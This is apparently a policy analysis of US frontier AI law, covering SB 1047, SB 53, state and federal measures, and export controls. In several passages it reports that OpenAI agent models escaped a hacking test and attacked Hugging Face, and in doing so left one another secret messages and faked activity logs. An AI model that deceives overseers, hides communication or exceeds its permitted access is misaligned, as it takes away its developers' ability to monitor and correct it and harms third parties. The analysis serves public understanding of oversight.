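Suppose two developers have each finished a similar model and can either test it for another month or release it now. The table shows one developer's expected profit, using invented figures. An accident would drive customers away from both companies, so both do better if both test.

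| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | $950 million | $700 million |
| **Developer releases now** | $1.1 billion | $900 million |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more by releasing now. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and earn $900 million each, although each would have earned $950 million if both had tested. Johnson said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should", but a developer in this position loses $200 million by slowing down alone.

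A law can change the choice if the expected penalty for breaking it is large enough. In this example, anything above $200 million would make testing the better option whatever the rival did. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act set penalties at 5% to 15% of a model's computing costs, which Rinehart calculates as $5 million to $15 million for a $100 million model. The bill's sponsor, state legislator Alex Bores, said the aim was to ensure that no company gained by cutting corners or abandoning its safety plan. On these figures, the fines alone would have been far too small to achieve that.

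The argument that requirements stop companies from undercutting one another on safety is weaker when customers reward safety, since a developer known for careful testing might win business from banks and hospitals. American law also does not bind Chinese rivals, so even a requirement that stops American companies from undercutting one another may leave all of them under pressure from abroad.

### Voluntary commitments

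Twenty AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One tracker of those commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse, according to CSIS. In a separate 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Campaigners who want stricter laws have a reason to grade severely, and a company may test more than it reports. But outsiders could not verify that the other four had done such testing, which is a weakness of unenforceable promises.

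OpenAI's response to the July incident shows both the value and the limits of voluntary action. The company published a long account of its failures and worked with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, that independently investigated the models' behavior. It also delayed some training and promised to pace its models' capabilities when its safeguards needed to catch up. But according to the account, one OpenAI team had noticed unauthorized activity in late May, and the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. No US law required the promise about pacing, and a later chief executive could withdraw it.

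### Slow laws and irreversible harm

The first unauthorized message in OpenAI's timeline dates from May 12, and the alert that led staff to uncover the full intrusion came 68 days later, on July 19. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and Congress had still not passed it in early December. Supporters of stricter law conclude that legislators should act before the next jump in capabilities because they will not have time afterwards. Opponents can reply that a statute written in 2026 will be out of date by the time it takes effect. Both points favor letting an agency update the requirements, but opponents of strict regulation may distrust an agency with that much discretion more than an outdated statute.

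The strongest reason to act early is that some harms are permanent. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, and a developer can later release a model it held back, but nobody can recall published weights or undo an epidemic. This makes caution more valuable, especially if a delay brings new information about the danger.

That value has a limit. Suppose delaying a powerful model by a month costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at least

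$1 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.2 percentage points

A month's delay for testing is justified if it would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, but not if it would cut it from 0.01% to 0.005%. Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", letting a tiny chance of an enormous harm justify any expense. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies before an AI-designed drug arrives. No experiment can settle the probability of catastrophe, so two people can agree about every downside described in this section and still want very different laws.

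### Who wants what

Neither party has a single position on how strict the law should be. Roll Call described the following views in September 2026.

| Lawmakers | Position |
|---|---|
| Mike Johnson (Republican), House Speaker | Companies can regulate themselves. |
| Thom Tillis (Republican) | Industry should design its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law with consequences for violators. |
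| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department should run a program to test advanced AI. |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) and Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Powerful models need a kill switch, and the Department of Homeland Security should be able to order shutdowns. |
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers should publish safety frameworks, and federal law should override state laws on AI development for three years. |
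| Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | The government should set strong standards with independent testing, and a weak federal law should not override state laws. |

President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" that month, and Tillis publicly rejected the description. Democrats disagreed about the Obernolte and Trahan bill. Some disliked that it would override state law, while Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Hawley and Blumenthal argued in a letter quoted by Solender that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

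Advocates of stricter law also differ in what they want. Some safety advocates opposed the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws, even though it would create new federal duties. People whose main concern is discrimination or privacy may have little interest in any of these bills. CSIS notes that the state frontier bills, unlike the EU's code of practice for frontier developers, do not cover threats to fundamental rights. A civil-rights group could reasonably want a strict law on hiring software and have no preference about how strict the frontier law is.

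The industry is just as divided, sometimes within one company. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. OpenAI, which supported licensing in 2023, has since proposed its own federal framework. In the preamble, reproduced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges concerns about biological misuse, cyberattacks and the autonomy of AI systems.

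OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has meanwhile backed Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million, alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The fund planned to spend millions of dollars against Bores because he sponsored the RAISE Act, according to AllMind AI's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*. By the estimates above, even the stricter version of that law would have cost a large developer less than $300,000 in first-year paperwork. The donors may have feared larger costs from delayed releases, or from other states and Congress copying the law.

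## State laws from SB 1047 to SB 53 and its successors

The RAISE Act, which made Bores a target, descends from SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan and meet a broad duty of care, and it would have let the attorney general sue them over harm their models caused. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the plan but leave out the duty of care, and Illinois also requires audits. States moved from liability toward transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

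### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version of SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. CSIS notes that it also placed duties on auditors and companies that provide computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers.

| Part of SB 1047 | Form | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Management-based requirement | Write a plan before training, give it to the attorney general and follow it |
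| Reasonable care | General duty | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage |
| Shutdown | Prescriptive rule | Be able to stop training and turn off every copy under its control |
| Audit | Prescriptive rule | Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 |
| Incident reports | Prescriptive rule | Report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours |

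The shutdown duty in SB 1047 could also be considered a narrow outcome standard, because the developer could choose the mechanism. Otherwise the bill set no result that officials could measure in advance. The duty of reasonable care was its most open-ended part. A developer might have followed its plan fully and still have broken the law if a court found the plan careless. That would have closed the main gap in a planning duty, which is that a developer can comply by following a careless plan, but it would have left developers unsure what a court would require.

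SB 1047 would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that is $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a repeat.

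These terms were already less strict than those in the original bill. In August 2024, legislators replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of reasonable care, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and swapped a proposed new agency for a smaller board. They also limited civil penalties to cases in which harm had occurred or was imminent, so the attorney general could not have collected a fine just because a developer's plan was poor.

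### The fight over the bill and the veto

Supporters thought California was unusually well placed to act while Congress did not. Brookings noted that the state has major AI developers and produces 14.5% of US economic output, so its rules could achieve much of what a national standard would. Opponents also had this reach in mind, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described intense lobbying by the tech industry against what would have been a de facto national standard.

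Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Other critics warned that the bill's thresholds could become obsolete and miss smaller but dangerous models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The first complaint is a reason to cover fewer models, while the second is a reason to cover more.

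In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote the bill, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that the state should leave the matter to Washington. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of where people used the system or whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

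Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Newsom's veto message line by line in the newsletter thezvi, thought Newsom had made the bill sound much more burdensome than it was. He argued that most of the safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes the planning duty fairly but understates the duty of reasonable care, which could have made a developer answer for a bad policy.

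Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall only on large companies. Its requirements depend no more on where people use a model than SB 1047's did. The larger difference is that SB 53 requires less of developers.

### Colorado's law on uses of AI

Colorado already had a law that depended on how people used AI. Governor Jared Polis had signed the AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It applied to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or rent them a home. It had no compute threshold and was not about catastrophes.

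As signed, the act required the developers of these systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This was a general duty, like the one in SB 1047, but it came with management-based requirements. A business using such a system had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's impact and let people appeal to a human where feasible. If the business did what the act prescribed, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to disprove this. Only the attorney general could sue under the act.

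A duty to avoid discrimination is easier to check than a duty to avoid catastrophe, because discrimination happens often. If a hiring tool passes 30% of 10,000 male applicants and 20% of 10,000 female applicants, anyone with the records can see the gap. The gap alone does not prove illegal discrimination.

The act also covered far more businesses than a frontier law does, including many that had bought their software from others and could not see how it worked. Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision, so in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the start to June 30, 2026, which gave them another regular session to rewrite it.

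### The California Report and "trust but verify"

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to recommend an evidence-based approach. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up their recommendations as "trust but verify", a phrase from Cold War arms control.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes a dilemma for governments. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The proposed solution is a law that produces evidence. Such a law lets companies choose their own safety practices, because they know the most about their models, but requires them to disclose what they did and what they found. Others then check those claims. For this, the California Report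 favored having independent experts test models for weaknesses.

In July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations. That version would have required developers to hire outside evaluators, but the legislature had removed the requirement by September, leaving the bill much stronger on disclosure than on verification. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the incidents that developers must report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Newsom's office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for both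 innovation and public safety.

### What SB 53 requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, creates two classes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company that builds on an existing model must add its own computation to that used for the original. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

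**Frameworks.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does then;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it manages models used only inside the company, including the risk that one evades oversight.

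SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its use of outside assessors, so a developer could comply by stating that it seldom uses them. The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A small developer's report needs little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

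SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that a developer uses only internally, but a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might have nothing to report under that heading if a foreign spy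 stole its best model.

**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

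But the whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has only California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law and so may not help if the danger is legal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the California State Assembly analysis lists contractors among those who lost protection.

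Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each missing document, misleading statement, unreported incident or breach of its framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act, but it sets no fine for violating them.

SB 53 does not let the state approve or reject a framework, set a minimum level of safety, test a model, order an audit or stop a release. State officials also cannot change the thresholds as technology changes. The Department of Technology will recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature must pass any changes. SB 1047 would have let officials revise the compute threshold themselves. SB 53 gives government bodies few ways to verify companies' claims beyond the companies' own reports, tips from the public and employees, and the attorney general's power to investigate and sue, although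 *Trust but Verify* describes California's approach as empowering those bodies to verify such claims.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment, because the law requires companies to disclose what they intend but does not verify what they do. The principles are one framework among many, and a law meant to gather evidence will naturally score badly on a test of control. But the complaint about verification doesn't depend on the scoring.

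### New York and Illinois

New York loosened its requirements as California had between SB 1047 and SB 53, but within a single statute, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and by the end of March 2026 amendments had removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its compulsory audits.

Illinois then went further than California on outside checks with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

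| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (summaries differ) |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
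| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer files ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is the source for the fines, filing duties and 72-hour figure for Illinois. It described SB 315 while the bill awaited the governor's signature. New York's act also lets the state write more detailed rules, so officials may be able to add requirements without a new statute.

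Companies pay for their own audits under the Illinois law, which makes the audits a weaker check. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law also creates no system for licensing or overseeing auditors. Virginia's legislature dropped a plan to license independent verification organizations and in 2026 ordered a study of how such a system might work. A Michigan bill would require audits, but CSIS did not think it was close to passing. A Massachusetts bill would leave audits optional.

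### How frameworks have changed

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, but it can also rewrite the framework, so how developers revise these documents matters about as much as what they contain. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every findable public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. Of the commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

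Readers would often not have known about the changes. The developer had published some account of what it had changed for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes, including new commitments.

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general type of commitment, or no direction | 134 | 34% |
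| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. In their accounts, they failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set a threshold at a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The new version dropped the reference to doubling the 2020–2024 pace, and the company described its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

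Zhu found no sign that SB 53 had improved matters. Companies' accounts of their revisions did not identify 60% of the changes before January 2026 and 67% after, although there were far too few revisions to judge the law's effect. Zhu's explanation is that SB 53 requires companies to justify why a framework changed, but readers need a list of what changed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. If that document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the law required a justification.

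These figures warrant some caution. Language models did much of the classifying, using a codebook that Zhu wrote, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. The models disagreed about what counted as a full or a partial account, but the overall rates varied by only a few points. Weakening a commitment can also be reasonable, as when a developer drops a test that turned out to be useless. The document that binds a company under SB 53 may not be its best-known one. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance framework whose change log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the log against them.

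### Alleged violations

In February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation of a violation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

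Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* made a similar complaint about Google, which promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. When Google updated Deep Think, a spokesperson said it ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the earlier evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Google said it had done additional safety evaluations before the launch. If Model Republic is right, a new frontier model was publicly available for a week without the report that should have come with it.

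Both disputes depend on what the companies' own wording means. A watchdog can compare a framework with a press release, but it can't see whether a company ran a test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

### The incident that did not count

The hardest test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. The table compares the law's four kinds of critical safety incident with what is publicly known about the hack.

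| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No. Nobody is known to have been hurt. |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No. The damage was far too small. |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but without known injuries. |
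| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so on a plain reading the exclusion might well not apply. The question would then be whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to an outside investigation that Mission Local describes, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators published their report in late August, after the state had given its view.

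Those investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had access only because OpenAI invited them. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected something irregular as early as May. They also agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. An auditor appointed under a statute might not have had to accept those terms.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He had an interest in saying so, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, but the bill's text partly supports him. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. The yearly audits would also have begun by then, though it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. Representatives Zoe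 Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

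### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta blames the missing safeguards for the intrusion.

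In the suit, California's attorney general calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a very old general duty under which a state can act against conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. SB 53 leaves such claims intact because its duties add to those in other laws. California chose to require published plans rather than impose a broad duty of care, but its attorney general is relying on a broad duty in the state's most prominent case against a frontier developer. A court must now decide whether that duty covers an internal test that went wrong, which might have been easier to decide under SB 1047.

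### What California has yet to settle

Nobody outside government can yet count the incidents that developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California Agency Reports lists the first official summary, which will give only anonymized totals, as due on January 1, 2027. A low total might mean that models are causing few problems, or that the law's definition of an incident excludes most problems.

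*Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California must build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The report leaves California to make several decisions about how to run the law, such as how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports officials should look at first. One of its authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another at Anthropic, which has to file them. These ties give the report inside knowledge but are also a reason to read it with care.

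## Federal executive policy under Biden and Trump

California could regulate developers by passing a statute, but a president acting without Congress must either persuade companies to make promises or use powers granted by an existing statute, such as one on defense production or export control. Biden and Trump have done both. The table sorts their main steps by form and by how much each required of developers.

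| Step | Form | Strictness for developers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST risk framework, January 2023 | Management-based | Very light and voluntary |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Mostly management-based | Light and voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Prescriptive reporting rule | Light but compulsory |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Instructions to agencies | None |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Instructions to agencies | None |
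| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | Government testing against a secret threshold | Light and voluntary on paper |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Licensing | Very strict, for 18 days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Management-based | Light and voluntary |

### Early promises

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It advises organizations to make someone responsible for these risks, identify them, measure them and act on the findings. It does not set an acceptable level of risk. A 2024 Colorado act later gave the framework some legal force in that state by requiring businesses to consider it when designing their risk programs.

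The White House commitments of July 2023 were more specific. Companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of the year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments themselves carried no penalty for breaking them, but a company that publicly promises a test and then skips it may face a claim that it deceived consumers.

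### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 made part of this a legal duty. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and its safety test results. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

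Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense and demand information from companies. Willfully refusing to provide the information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Critics reasonably objected that Congress had not meant the act for supervising software in peacetime, but no court ruled on the objection while the order was in force.

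The White House's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was addressed mostly to federal agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. The order set no minimum level of safety and gave no official the power to block a release. Even the highest estimate of the cost of the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule was under $1 million per company. The Republican Party's 2024 platform called the order dangerous and promised to repeal it for hindering innovation, but this doesn't match what the text required of developers.

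Critics had a better argument about where the order might lead, since agencies could later have turned their guidance into binding rules. The Biden administration did become stricter in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It capped exports of AI chips to many countries and would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. But that rule rested on export law, not on Order 14110. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

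### The first year of Trump's second term

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended developers' duty to report before the Commerce Department had finished the rule setting out the details.

The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as the US government's *Winning the Race* (2025), recommended that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks and that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. It imposed no requirements on developers. In January 2026, a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about turning parts of the plan into legislation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

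Executive Order 14365, issued on December 11, 2025, created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that the administration considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose rules conflicted with federal aims. The order made exceptions for child safety, computing infrastructure and state procurement, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). An executive order can't override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

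The order didn't stop the states from regulating frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. By March 2026 lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills. Colorado did repeal its AI Act in May 2026 and replace it with a narrower law that drops the risk-management programs, as Mills reports, but its governor had wanted changes since 2024, so the order was at most one cause. The White House also proposed federal legislation in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but Congress has not enacted it.

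### The June 2026 order

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, officials began discussing an order under which the government would review models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. A White House official called the reports "speculation".

On June 2 Trump signed something milder, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

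- ask whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public may wait longer. A developer that ignored the framework would break no law, and the order bars the use of this section to create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government.

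The threshold is based on what a model can do, so it avoids the weakness of compute as a proxy for capability. But it is secret, and it only determines which models are covered. The order sets no result that would keep a model off the market, so it contains no outcome standard for release. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 but had no plans to publish it.

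### Export licenses for Mythos and Fable

In a letter of June 12, ten days after Trump signed that order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

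Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions about it before a House committee in July.

On paper, US citizens and lawful residents could still use both models. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government then relaxed the restriction in stages:

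- **June 26:** Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 without a license. Mills puts the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **June 30:** Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.
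- **July 1:** Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mills reports that the trigger was a way around the models' safeguards that could have exposed their full hacking abilities. If so, the government faced a real danger, but the letter did not specify which military uses the government feared.

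### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export bureau confidentially notify a single company of a new license requirement. According to Harvard Law Review, the legal basis is novel and uncertain. One regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

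The larger problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as receiving an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A user who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's case is much stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly.

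The Commerce Department could reply that foreign developers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, as Anthropic itself has warned. But the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access count as a release for models but not for ordinary software. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to make controlled items, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

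The AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for model weights, giving the government a stronger legal basis for part of the letter. The administration gave up that published power when it rescinded the rule, and had to improvise a replacement a year later. Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23, but the government withdrew the restriction a week later, so a court may have little to decide.

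### The approved customers for GPT-5.6

At the end of June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) that officials would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed to the list of approved partners only after officials pressed it to delay the release, according to Quartz (2026).

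This was a request, and a White House official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI had just seen a rival switch off its two best models because of a government letter. By July 10, both companies' latest models had received what Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) called "nods" from the government before wide release. The companies had faced threats of export controls and negotiated with several agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another.

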